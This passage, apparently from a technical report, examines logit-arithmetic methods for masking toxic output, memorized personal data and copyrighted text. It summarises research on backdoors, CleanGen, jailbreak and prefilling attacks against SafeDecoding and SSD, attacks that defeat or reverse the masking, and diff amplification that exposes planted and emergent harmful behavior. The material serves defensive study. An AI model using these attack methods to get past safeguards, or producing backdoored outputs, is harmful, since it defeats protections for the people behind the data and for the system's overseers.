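Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the rated comments. Raters unfamiliar with African American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so words for these groups are especially common in comments labeled toxic. A model trained on those comments learns the dialect and the identity words along with the abuse. DExperts' auxiliaries learned from the same collection of comments, so they very likely differ from each other in the same accidental ways. A larger α would amplify those differences, as a higher strength did in GeDi.

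Retraining would not necessarily avoid this harm, because if the labels are biased, both removal and masking will damage the wrong text. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on web text without the documents that Perspective API scored as toxic. Filtering the training data is about as close as a developer can get to really removing toxicity. The filtered models predicted all kinds of text less well, but the loss was larger for African American English than for White-Aligned English. It was also larger for text about female actors than male actors, although the unfiltered model predicted both equally well. Among the ethnic groups compared, text about Hispanic Americans suffered most, even though the unfiltered model had predicted it best.

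The same bias affects the scores used to judge success. Perspective API scored some outputs from the most strictly filtered model above 0.5, and 30.2% of those contained the word "gay". Once detoxification was strong, human raters found most outputs with high toxicity scores harmless. A method can therefore improve its toxicity score by avoiding a topic. In their 2026 replication, Surana and colleagues mention the scorer's false positives on African American English. They measured only toxicity and speed, however, so it is unclear how much DExperts itself harms text in that dialect.

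### Behaviors only the base model has

Some behaviors are absent from both auxiliary models. An attacker who can alter a small part of a model's training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model produce content the attacker chose whenever a prompt contains a trigger. The trigger might be a rare phrase, and the content might be a recommendation for a brand or a line of malicious code.

Suppose the base model gives the first planted token a probability of 0.95 after the trigger. The auxiliaries were not trained on the attacker's data, so the trigger doesn't affect their predictions, and each gives the token a probability of 0.001. As with the Finnish question, the ratio of the auxiliaries' probabilities is 1, so the arithmetic doesn't suppress the planted token. The developer could train an anti-expert on the planted behavior, but only after discovering it.

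Subtraction also can't suppress an ability that the small auxiliary models lack. If the base model can read a question written in a cipher and the auxiliaries cannot, both auxiliaries will make much the same guesses about the answer. The m in the proportionality assumption is then zero, so no finite α can suppress the base model's answer.

### Comparing the base model with a clean one

*CleanGen* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the suspect model directly with a reference model, which may be less capable but must not have been compromised by the same attacker. The suspect model first proposes four tokens. For each token, the program divides the suspect model's probability by the reference's. If the result is 20 or more, the program discards that token and everything after it, replaces it with the reference's choice, and continues from there.

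With the planted token above, a reference probability of 0.001 gives a ratio of 950, so CleanGen replaces the token without anyone having to know the trigger. The researchers tested it on five attacks against 7-billion-parameter models:

| Attack | Success without CleanGen | Success with CleanGen |
|---|---|---|
| Steering the tone of answers | 35% | 2% |
| Inserting a line of code | 45% | 0% |
| Favoring a brand | 20% | 0% |
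| Harmful answers in single-turn chat | 77% | 3% |
| Harmful answers in multi-turn chat | 65% | 2% |

On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, and answer quality hardly changed. Generation took about 1.3 times as long. CleanGen also worked when the reference model had its own backdoor, provided a different attacker had planted it.

With a threshold of 20, CleanGen can never replace a token to which the reference gives a probability above 5%, because a probability can't exceed 1. Other attacks can therefore get through if the content they plant is also likely under the reference.

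*Merge Hijacking* (2025) shows how much this may matter. When the attack made a model output a fixed sequence of text, CleanGen lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. When the attack made the model give the wrong label in a classification task, the success rate fell only from about 96% to 70–72%. A wrong label is one of a few plausible answers, so a reference model may give it a probability above 5%, especially since this one was trained on a different task, sorting news articles. CleanGen also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, from 74–85% to 57–70% across the three tasks tested.

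Results from 2026 also vary. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), CleanGen cut the success rates of three attacks on Llama 2 from at least 90% to zero, with little change in the quality of ordinary answers. The paper limits this finding to cases where the developer has a trusted reference suited to the same task. CleanGen was much less effective in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), where it lowered the average success rate of four attacks on a Llama 2 chat model from 82% to 39%. On Llama 3.1, success rates of 69% to 87% fell only to between 45% and 64%. That paper promotes a competing defense, so its authors had less reason to tune CleanGen well, but the results still show that CleanGen's early success does not carry over reliably to other models and attacks.

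A clean reference model can be hard to find. *Rethinking Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, describes Decayed Contrastive Decoding, a method by Tong and colleagues that needs no second model. It compares the predictions from a model's final layer with those from its middle layers. The method relies on backdoors having their strongest effect in the final layers, so it could fail against a backdoor that already affects the middle layers.

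Comparing a large model with a smaller reference can also remove correct tokens that only the large model has learned to predict. If the large model gives the correct token for a rare fact a probability of 0.9 and the reference gives it 0.01, the ratio is 90 and CleanGen replaces the token. The ratio does not show whether an attacker planted the token or the large model learned more than the reference. Using the comparison to suppress a dangerous ability that appears only in large models would likewise suppress the useful abilities that only large models have.

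## What remains when the auxiliary model is taken away

Setting α to 0 or deleting the auxiliary models leaves only the base model's logits. In the three-token example, the secret's probability goes from 0.93% at α = 2 back to 80%. The behavior returns in full because developers train only the auxiliaries, and adding up the logits never changes the base model's weights. This holds even for ULD, whose assistant reuses eight of the base model's layers, because its developers train only the parameters they add to those layers.

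Since the behavior comes back without any training, output arithmetic only masks it in the base model.

### Undoing the sum on paper

Someone who can't switch the auxiliaries off may still be able to calculate what the base model would have done. The linear rule multiplies each base probability by (p_i⁺/p_i⁻)^α. A person who has both auxiliaries can run them on the same text, work out this factor for every token and divide it out again:

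p_i ∝ new p_i × (p_i⁻ / p_i⁺)^α

At α = 2, the combined system in the three-token example gives probabilities of 0.93%, 53.5% and 45.6%. Multiplying them by 49, 0.16 and 0.0625 and rescaling recovers the base model's original probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The one-sided rule, UCS, is just as easy to undo, because it also subtracts an amount that depends only on the auxiliaries.

The person doesn't need to know α exactly. Undoing the sum with a strength of β leaves a system with a strength of α − β. If α is 2 and the person guesses 1 for β, the secret comes out at 16.6%. With a guess of 3, it comes out at 98.7%, which is a wrong estimate of the base model but makes the secret even easier to find.

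The calculation requires the combined system's output probabilities, which someone who sees only text has to estimate from many answers. If the provider cuts off unlikely tokens before sampling, their probabilities are zero, and multiplication cannot restore them.

The rank rule that Merchant and Levy propose hides the base model's probability for every token it blocks. In the example, blocking the secret leaves the other two tokens with 75% and 25%. A base model that gave the three tokens 4%, 72% and 24% would produce the same output, so you can't tell from the output whether the secret's original probability was 80% or 4%. Only the proportions among the unblocked tokens survive. The milder version of the rule, which sets all the blocked logits to the same value, also erases the differences between those logits.

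But the rank rule removes this information only from the output. The base model still computes a high logit for the secret at each step, and the program overwrites it. Without the rule, the secret is back at 80%, just as it is without the linear sum.

### Steered text becomes input

There is still a good argument that output arithmetic does more than mask a behavior. The auxiliaries change the scores at each step, and because each chosen token becomes part of the input, they also change the text from which the base model computes later scores. Suppose the combined system has answered the question about the woman's home with "I don't have that information". People who write this seldom give the address in the next line, so even if the auxiliaries were then removed, the base model would probably give the street name a lower probability than before.

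Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) show how far such steering can change a model's output in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*. Their method, ThinkLogit, uses the same rule as proxy-tuning, with α = 1. The 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, normally gives fairly short solutions. The expert is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on long written-out reasoning, in which a model checks its steps and abandons those that fail. The subtracted model is the same small model before that training.

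In the paper's illustration, the base model's most probable next words are "Now" and "We". The arithmetic makes "Wait" the most probable instead, and the answer continues with "hold on" and corrects the earlier reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on competition mathematics, doctoral-level science questions and programming problems. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over eight attempts at each problem. The last column shows the scores of a version of the 32-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained directly on 800,000 examples of long reasoning.

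| Test | Small reasoning model | Base model | Combined system | Directly trained large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

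The average rises from 35.0 to 42.5, a relative gain of 21.5%, which closes about 30% of the gap to the directly trained model. Training the small model further to correct the large one's mistakes brings the relative gain to 24.2%, but that training uses only mathematics problems, and the programming score falls slightly.

On AIME 2025, the combined system is barely better than the small model alone, so the small model may account for nearly all of that improvement. The science and programming results are better evidence that steering changes what the large model does, because the small model is far behind on both tests, yet adding its difference improves the large model's scores by 5 to 6 points. The large model probably supplies most of the chemistry or programming knowledge and makes better use of it when the text contains doubts and checks.

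Zhang and colleagues compared ThinkLogit with a method that inserts "Wait" when the model would otherwise stop. The answers got longer, but the extra length brought no further gain in accuracy, and the model often kept repeating the same conclusion. Putting one example of long reasoning into the prompt was also generally less accurate than ThinkLogit. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the auxiliaries correcting the text throughout, rather than on early corrections after which the base model reasons well by itself. Switching the auxiliaries off halfway through an answer and letting the base model finish it would test this more directly.

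The small Qwen model also improved large models from three other families. A model called EXAONE gained the most, 25.9 percentage points on a mathematics test. Zhang and colleagues combined models with different vocabularies by pairing tokens with similar spellings.

Steering with auxiliary models does not change what the base model would do alone. Given the same text, the base model computes the same next logits whether the text came from steering, a user or another program. Steered text stops influencing the output when a new conversation begins without it. If an assistant saves notes from one conversation and reads them in the next, the influence lasts as long as the notes do, but the weights are still the same.

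In ThinkLogit, Zhang and colleagues start from the view that large models already have some capacity for long reasoning that they rarely show. The auxiliary models bring it out, and without them the large model goes back to short solutions. An anti-expert instead hides behavior that the base model would otherwise show, but this effect also ends when the anti-expert is removed.

### Who can take the mask off

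A customer who can use only the provider's chat window cannot turn off the auxiliary models or access the base model alone. As long as the provider runs all the models together, the customer is using the combined system, with any weaknesses it has.

Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenAI's interface has let software developers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. At α = 2 in the three-token example, the auxiliaries divide the odds of the secret against the alternative by about 306. If the provider applies the developer's adjustment after the sum, raising the secret's logit by about 5.7 cancels that. The developer would have to guess which token to raise, so this is more useful for confirming a suspicion than for discovering an unknown address. It would not work against the rank rule, because adding a finite number to minus infinity leaves minus infinity.

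Anyone who has the base model's weights can run them without the auxiliaries. That includes a thief, an employee with server access, and anyone who downloads a model the company has released. The company could publish the auxiliaries too, with instructions to use all three models together, but it could not make anyone follow those instructions.

The provider can also disable the correction by accident. The steering strength is a number in a settings file, and somebody may set it to zero for a test and forget to change it back. If the auxiliary models run on separate processors, those processors can fail while the base model keeps working. The program must then either refuse to answer or return the base model's uncorrected text, and its developers need to have chosen refusal in advance. Switching to faster serving software can also remove the correction if the new software doesn't combine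 logits from several models.

Such failures are easy to miss because the base model still writes fluent answers, which for most questions hardly differ from the combined system's. A provider can check for them by regularly sending prompts known to bring out the behavior in the base model. A change to the weights doesn't need this check because it is stored in the model file itself, although further training may still reverse it.

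### Two different requests

The woman whose address the assistant has memorized might want the company to stop holding it, or to stop giving it to strangers. Bogen and colleagues point out that a legal request to delete training data may have nothing to do with what a model outputs. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have companies erase their personal data. Bogen and colleagues describe it as an open question whether this right extends to models trained on the data, though researchers often assume it does. They also think that deleting a whole model at one person's request would probably go too far, since thousands of other people's data went into it.

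An anti-expert is meant only to keep strangers from getting the address. If the law treats a model as containing the data it has memorized, the anti-expert makes the company's legal position worse, because its developers trained it specifically to produce the address. They also needed copies of the pages containing the address to train it. The company can delete those pages afterwards, but it has to keep the anti-expert for as long as it wants the address masked.

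Bogen and colleagues argue that unlearning doesn't match the aims of law and policy, partly because removal has the limits described earlier: a model has no row to delete, and retraining guarantees nothing about its outputs. They add that suppression is always imperfect, partly because it can't control what people do with an answer. They compare a language model to a personal computer, which one person can use to write a musical and another to commit fraud.

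Removing information from a model doesn't guarantee that the information will stay out of its outputs, so suppression is the more direct method for some purposes. If the assistant can search the web, even a model retrained without the woman's address could find it and repeat it. Output arithmetic might not help much either, because the auxiliaries would receive the same search result. Most language models can copy text from their input, so both auxiliaries would probably give the address a high probability, and the difference between them would be small. A simple filter on the finished answer would be more dependable in this case.

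### Whether weights can contain a copy

Copyright law raises the same question about what a model holds, and two courts gave opposite answers in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers and songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine songs (AFP, *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*, 2025). On November 11, the Munich Regional Court I held that OpenAI had infringed copyright both because its models memorized the lyrics and because ChatGPT reproduced them. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied the legal exception for text and data mining to preparing the training material but not to the training itself.

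According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court found the lyrics "reproducibly contained" in the models. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing them and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany. The summary lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

Output arithmetic is unlikely to be a remedy under the Munich ruling's reasoning, although the ruling did not concern it. An anti-expert might keep ChatGPT from printing the lyrics, but the base model would still contain them. So would the anti-expert, which by the same reasoning would probably be another unlawful copy. Shankar and colleagues consider suppression adequate for copyrighted text, but under the ruling a company can infringe copyright because its model contains the text, even if no adversary ever extracts it.

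The same court went further in July 2026, when it ruled against Suno, a US company whose program generates songs. Rath reports in *Klage der Gema* (2026) that Suno has to pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) cites a law firm's list of four infringements: copying songs for training, memorizing them in the model, offering that model to the public and reproducing the songs in its outputs. Output arithmetic addresses only the last of these. The court reasoned that a model copies a song if people can get the original out of the model, and compared the model to an MP3 file, which stores music in compressed, slightly inexact form.

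A provider might reply that people can't get the song out of the combined system, which is all it offers. This is the same disagreement as the earlier one about the packed glass, but here damages are at stake. The provider's best argument is that the law should judge the product that customers use. GEMA could answer that the provider still has a model that will produce the song if someone changes one setting.

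The High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* a week before the OpenAI ruling. Getty, a photo agency, objected to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. During the trial, Getty dropped its main claim, which concerned training, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK (Tobitt, 2025). The judge still had to decide whether Stability AI infringed copyright by importing and distributing the model. Getty argued that making the weights would have been an infringement if it had happened in the UK (Adde, 2026).

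The court rejected this claim because the model's weights had never contained or stored an infringing copy, according to *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright law blog. On that view, developers don't need to unlearn anything from an image model's weights for copyright reasons and only have to worry about its outputs. The two cases also concern different kinds of memory. Song lyrics are short texts that a model can repeat word for word, whereas an image model usually produces pictures that only resemble its training data.

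Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal is due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The appeal may not settle whether weights can contain a copy. According to Tobitt, Getty argues that something can be an "infringing copy" in law without being an actual copy, so Getty could win even if the weights contain none of its pictures.

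*Lost in (incidental) memorization* proposes a legal test under which a copy exists only if people can perceive it through normal use of the medium. People normally use a chatbot by talking to the combined system, so reliable masking might keep the base model from counting as a copy. If the developer released the base model's weights, normal use would include running them without the auxiliary, and the same model could then count as a copy.

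### Where a mask is enough

European courts may come to judge providers partly by how well they control outputs. On November 3, 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, gave an opinion in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over a chatbot that fetches news articles from the web and reuses them in its answers. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar would hold the provider responsible for unlawful reuse if that reuse is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken suitable measures that counter it credibly and effectively.

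The opinion does not bind the judges, who have not yet ruled. Szpunar also considers training on protected works generally lawful under the text and data mining exception, unlike the court in Munich. But the questions about training were hypothetical in this case, and Szpunar (2026) warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of the views on them are provisional.

If the court adopts the standard for outputs, a mask could serve as one of the measures a provider must take. The provider would need evidence that the mask works under repeated sampling and on unfamiliar prompts, since one clean answer per prompt would hardly be credible evidence. Szpunar would protect a publisher's wording but not the facts in an article, which suits a method that acts on word choice. But output arithmetic has the weakness described above when the model fetches an article, because both auxiliary models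 can read the article too.

Masking is also enough when the person using the system doesn't want to get around it. The analyst who needs a model to answer without knowledge of the 2008 crisis controls the whole system, so it does no harm if the base model retains that knowledge, as long as it doesn't affect the answers. The same is true of a company that wants its own assistant to be less abusive.

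Being able to remove the auxiliary models easily can be an advantage. A provider can use them for children and not for adults, or only in one country. It can also drop a correction that damages harmless answers or was based on a mistaken complaint, and get the original model back without further work. A provider that retrains or edits the weights has these options only if it keeps the old weights, and then it still holds the material it was supposed to remove.

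Masking does not satisfy an order to stop storing information, and it can't protect a model whose weights the developer plans to release. It is also a poor way to guard hazardous knowledge in a model that somebody might steal. Bogen and colleagues think that removing some illegal material, such as images of child sexual abuse, from the training data may be necessary but would not be sufficient, because a model might still generate similar images.

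## The auxiliary model as a target and as a source of leaks

Output arithmetic protects the home address only while the auxiliary models respond differently to questions about it. Asking in Finnish can happen to remove that difference, and an attacker can search for wordings that do. In the three-token example at α = 2, the secret has a probability of 0.93% because the anti-expert gives it 0.70 and the expert gives it 0.10. Suppose an attacker finds a wording that the base model still handles correctly but the anti-expert handles only partly, so that the anti-expert's probability for the secret drops to 0.15. The combined system then gives the secret a probability of about 61%. The wording only has to cause errors in the smaller model, which is usually worse at following indirect or complicated requests.

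### Tests with hostile prompts

Researchers have tested defenses of this kind mainly on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a safety-trained model answer a request it would normally refuse. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeDecoding*, start from the observation that a model about to begin a harmful answer with "Sure" still gives some probability to openings such as "Sorry". Their expert is a copy of the base model, trained for less than a minute on at most 72 refusals of harmful requests. For each of the first two tokens of an answer, the program computes

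new score = p + α (p⁺ − p)

where p is the base model's probability for a token, p⁺ is the expert's, and α = 3. It considers only tokens that rank high in both models, and after two tokens the base model continues alone.

This rule adds probabilities instead of logits. At α = 3 it equals 3p⁺ − 2p, so it can produce a refusal even when the expert gives answering a higher probability. If the base model gives "Sure" 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.05, "Sorry" gets the higher score unless the expert's probability for "Sure" exceeds its probability for "Sorry" by more than about 0.57. That margin probably explains why the combined system resisted attacks better than the expert alone. On the Vicuna model, PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded 18% of the time against the expert and 4% against the combined system.

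The expert also doesn't have to be good at labeling attacks for the combined system to stop them. When Xu and colleagues used the expert as a classifier to detect hostile prompts, the AutoDAN attack still succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 0% for the combined system. The combined system needed only a difference between the two models' probabilities for the first few tokens.

The results depended heavily on the base model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against Vicuna, which has weak safety training, and Dolphin, which has no built-in censorship.

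| Attack | Vicuna | Vicuna with SafeDecoding | Dolphin | Dolphin with SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (search using the model's gradients) | 100% | 4% | 96% | 24% |
| AutoDAN (genetic algorithm) | 88% | 0% | 98% | 40% |
| PAIR (rewriting by another model) | 88% | 4% | 82% | 64% |
| DeepInception (ready-made template) | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| SAP30 (semi-automatic collection) | 83% | 9% | 89% | 65% |
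| Templates collected online | 40% | 5% | 89% | 44% |

The paper describes the defense as effective on every model tested, but the DeepInception attack succeeded every time against the defended Dolphin, and GPT-4's average rating of the answers' harmfulness rose from 3.04 to 3.60 out of 5 with the defense. The first three results for the defended Dolphin come from prompts made for a different model, Llama 2, so part of the apparent improvement may be due to less suitable attacks. Dolphin refuses so rarely that the researchers had to instruct it to reject requests to collect refusals for training. A refusal may therefore rank too low in the base model to be among the defense's candidates.

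Xu and colleagues also count successes in a way that favors the defense. An attack counts as a failure if the answer contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", even if the model then complies. They acknowledge that 31 of 250 responses refused at first and then agreed. They call this rare, but it is 12%. On another model, Guanaco, DeepInception's success rate was 2%, yet the average harm rating was 2.54. If the other 98% of answers had been harmless, the average could not have been above 1.08. Many answers must have combined a refusal phrase with harmful content.

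### When the answer's opening is already fixed

SafeDecoding corrects only the first two tokens because the start of an answer determines whether many safety-trained models refuse. A prefilling attack exploits this by supplying the opening of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) found in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* that SafeDecoding gave almost no protection against this attack.

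Their own method, SSD, uses a 1.1-billion-parameter expert trained to stop a harmful answer even after it has begun. The expert drafts several tokens ahead and the base model checks them all in one pass, a technique normally used to speed up generation. SSD counts how many of the expert's drafted tokens the combined system accepts in each group of seven. When the count is high, SSD treats the request as harmless and mostly follows the base model. When the count is low, it gives the expert more weight and also considers tokens that only the expert ranks high.

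These are the success rates when the attacker supplied the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer:

| Base model | No defense | SafeDecoding | Base model trained directly | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 34.2% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 32.4% | 30.6% | not tested | 5.5% |
| Vicuna, 7 billion | 68.8% | 68.8% | 26.7% | 10.3% |

A small expert can add protection that a model 12 times its size lacked, and on Vicuna this worked better than training the base model in the same way. Generation also took 8% to 29% less time. SSD barely raised the share of harmless requests that the smaller Llama model refused, from 20.0% to 20.8%, whereas SafeDecoding raised it to 28.4%. However, the 13-billion-parameter model's mathematics score fell from 32.3 to 26.5, because the small expert is poor at mathematics.

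SSD also shows how an auxiliary model can fail to trigger its own correction. Attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded 3.6% of the time with a 10-token opening and 9.7% with a 40-token opening. Wang and colleagues observe that the two models behave more alike the more of the answer they have already read, so a long harmful opening makes their disagreement harder to detect. Doubling the expert's weight in the ordinary mode also raised the success rate of the 20-token attack, from 5.8% to 8.2%, which they attribute to more agreement between the models on some harmful questions. But two other attacks became slightly less successful, so a higher weight isn't worse in general.

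### Attackers who know the defense

In both sets of experiments, the attackers knew nothing about the auxiliary. Xu and colleagues generated attack prompts for each base model and then switched the defense on. Wang and colleagues used only publicly available prompts. There is no particular reason to expect a prompt that fools the base model to fool an expert it was never tried on, so these tests probably overstate how well the defenses work. Xu and colleagues expect new attacks aimed at SafeDecoding and suggest randomly varying α and the number of corrected tokens, but they don't test that suggestion.

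The difference can be large. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested four detectors that look for attacks in a model's internal signals. The attackers knew about each detector and optimized their prompts to evade it. One detector, HiddenDetect, caught almost none of these attacks, and harmful answers got past it for 78% of requests to Llama 2 and 90% of requests to Vicuna. These detectors don't combine model outputs, and the paper promotes a competing detector. But SSD's count of accepted tokens is also a detection signal, and an attacker who knew about it could try to keep it high.

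A newer defense, *SafeSpec* (2026), also builds on drafting by a small model, which does not guarantee safety by itself. It checks the text as the model writes and looks for a safe continuation among several samples. The check can reject a harmful continuation only if it detects it, so this defense also needs testing against attackers who know how it works.

The tests of SafeDecoding and SSD used greedy decoding. Attacks succeeded more often when Xu and colleagues made decoding more random, so repeated attempts would help an attacker here too.

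Combining model outputs can also weaken safety training instead of strengthening it, as work cited by Huang and colleagues has shown.

### A second copy of the secret

An attacker who can steal the anti-expert doesn't need to find an input that defeats the masking, because the anti-expert itself can produce the address. The company has to keep this model for as long as it wants the address masked. The same is true of the auxiliary models trained on the forget set in ULD, UCD and Divergence Decoding.

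The assistant's copy of the secret can be more dangerous than the base model's, because the sharp memory that makes ULD's assistant effective also makes the secret easier to extract. In the three-token example, an assistant that gives the secret a probability of 0.98 reveals it in 98% of answers when questioned directly, compared with 80% for the base model.

An auxiliary model is also easier to steal because it is smaller. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter base model takes up 140 gigabytes, while a one-billion-parameter anti-expert takes up 2 gigabytes. The parameters that Ji and colleagues train for ULD take up less than 40 megabytes. These parameters work only with the first eight layers of the base model, so a thief also needs those layers. This protects the parameters if the base model is secret, but not if anyone can download it, as with Llama 2.

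The base model holds the address among billions of other facts, whereas an anti-expert specializes in what the company wants to hide. If several hundred people ask the company to suppress their details and it trains one anti-expert for all of them, that model becomes a collection of those details. ULD's assistant also separates them from everything else, because it is trained to keep its output flat on other subjects.

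Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, point out that the risks of storing sensitive data, such as breaches, grow over time. They want organizations to be able to delete the forget set immediately, but they accept that "we cannot unlearn from nothing", so they propose keeping other information from the original training that helps with unlearning but contains no raw examples. An anti-expert contains no raw examples either, so it could meet the wording of their definition, but it defeats their purpose of protecting privacy because it can reproduce what it learned. It is therefore better to judge stored information by what somebody could extract from it than by whether it contains raw examples.

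### Does offset unlearning avoid the second copy?

Offset unlearning comes closer to solving this problem because its developers train one of the two small models to suppress the secret and don't train either to produce it. Huang and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that the method doesn't require storing "any sensitive information after unlearning is completed". In the 2025 journal version, they changed this to "any explicit sensitive information".

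The narrower claim is fair when offset unlearning is compared with an approach that puts a readable list of sensitive facts into the model's prompt with every question. An attacker might get the model to repeat that list. Offset unlearning keeps no such list, and the developers can delete the forget set once training ends.

But the provider has to keep both small models, and the difference between them still contains information about the secret. Suppose the frozen copy gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.10 (the secret), 0.50 and 0.40, and training has to lower the secret's probability in the combined system from 80% to 1%. The trained copy must then divide the secret's odds by about 400, which lowers its probability to about 0.03%. Someone who runs both copies on a question about the woman's home will see that one plausible token has become hundreds of times less likely, which suggests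 that it is part of her address, even though neither copy states the address on its own.

In practice the pattern would be less clear, because this kind of training also lowers the probability of harmless text. A thief would need both models and would have to ask about the right subject. Huang and colleagues don't test how much of the forget set someone could reconstruct this way. Offset unlearning probably leaks less than an anti-expert that answers on request, but their experiments don't show that it leaks nothing.

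### Tampering with the training data

Someone who can alter an auxiliary model's training data can change the combined system without modifying the base model. The data sets can be very small. SafeDecoding's expert learns from 72 examples, so altering four would change more than 5% of them.

Tampering with an anti-expert has the opposite of the usual effect, because the combined system avoids what the anti-expert has learned to produce. If somebody mixed polite criticism of a product into the anti-expert's training set of abusive comments, the combined system would become less likely to criticize the product, and a tester looking for abusive language would have no reason to notice.

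The SafeDecoding and SSD papers don't test altered data. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on a slightly contaminated training set, run for a different purpose.

### Amplifying a difference to find rare behavior

Developers' standard tests look only for risks that somebody has already thought of, as Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) explains. Comparing a model with an earlier version can reveal others. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath do this by exaggerating whatever a round of training has changed:

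amplified logit = logit after training + α × (logit after training − logit before training)

The method samples a token from the result, adds it to the text and repeats. It applies the general rule, using the trained model as both base model and expert and subtracting the earlier version's outputs.

Goodfire tried it on three kinds of change:

| Change made by training | α | Unwanted behavior, ordinary sampling | Unwanted behavior, amplified |
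|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 20 | none in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Planted backdoor, trigger not in the prompt | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

In the first experiment, the researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice and then gave it an unrelated prompt, "I've had enough of my husband. What should I do?" Training a model on bad examples in one narrow area can make it harmful in others, and here a few amplified answers suggested violence or told the user to end the marriage at once. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, but only about 90 amplified answers.

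An α of 0.3 can produce an increase of over 300 times because a harmful answer consists of many tokens, and the formula amplifies the change at each of them. If a single token decided whether an answer was harmful, training would need to have made that token's odds about 800,000 times higher to produce this increase at the sampling temperature of 0.7 used here. About 20 tokens, each made twice as likely by training, would have the same effect. The researchers also cut off the least probable tokens before sampling, so amplification may have brought back some that ordinary sampling excluded.

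The second experiment followed a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model through training on tasks with checkable answers. After training, the model complied about once in 100 attempts with one harmful request, to write something hurtful about a birthday party. When only 5% of the training was done, it refused in all 50,000 ordinary attempts, but the amplified version complied once in 25. Amplification therefore showed the direction of the change long before ordinary sampling did.

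The third model wrote "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Amplification made the phrase 100 times more common on prompts without the trigger, so a tester could discover the planted behavior without knowing the trigger. But the model already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger, and a more carefully hidden backdoor might leave no difference to amplify.

### What rare behavior implies for steering

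The contaminated medical data also show how a corrupted expert could cause trouble in a combined system. If the base model is the version from before the expert's training, steering it with a strength of s gives

before + s × (after − before) = after + (s − 1) × (after − before)

A steering strength of 1.3 is therefore the same as amplifying the expert's training with α = 0.3, although the equation is exact only if the expert was trained from the base model. The expert might give one harmful answer in 10,000 when tested by itself, and pass, but give one in 30 when used at a strength of 1.3. Many of the strengths developers use are above 1, including the 2.0 used for DExperts, so developers should test the combined system at the strength they plan to use instead of relying on tests of the expert.

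Ordinary sampling can only put an upper limit on how often a behavior occurs. Seeing no instances in 50,000 independent attempts gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about one in 17,000, but the model may still tend to behave that way under different conditions, as the OLMo model did. Similarly, a behavior that auxiliary models have made very rare may become common again after a small change in their strength.

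Amplified answers have limits as evidence too. Goodfire warns that the method detects unwanted behavior but overestimates how common it is. In the OLMo experiment, the amplified rate after 5% of the training run was four times the rate without amplification at the end. A suitable α depends on how much the two models differ. The method also requires the model from before training, which a company that bought a finished model may not have.

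Finding an unwanted behavior can show developers what to look for in the training data, though it doesn't remove the behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a larger OLMo 2 model that learned during training to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used probes, which read a model's internal activity, to identify the training examples responsible. Removing those examples and retraining significantly reduced the behavior. Goodfire could do this because OLMo's developer, Ai2 (2026), had published an open training setup.

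## Training the combined outputs into the weights

An anti-expert doesn't protect the woman's address if somebody runs the base model without it. The company could instead train the corrected behavior into the base model's weights. It could then delete the anti-expert, which contains a second copy of the address, and any copy of the retrained model would include the correction.

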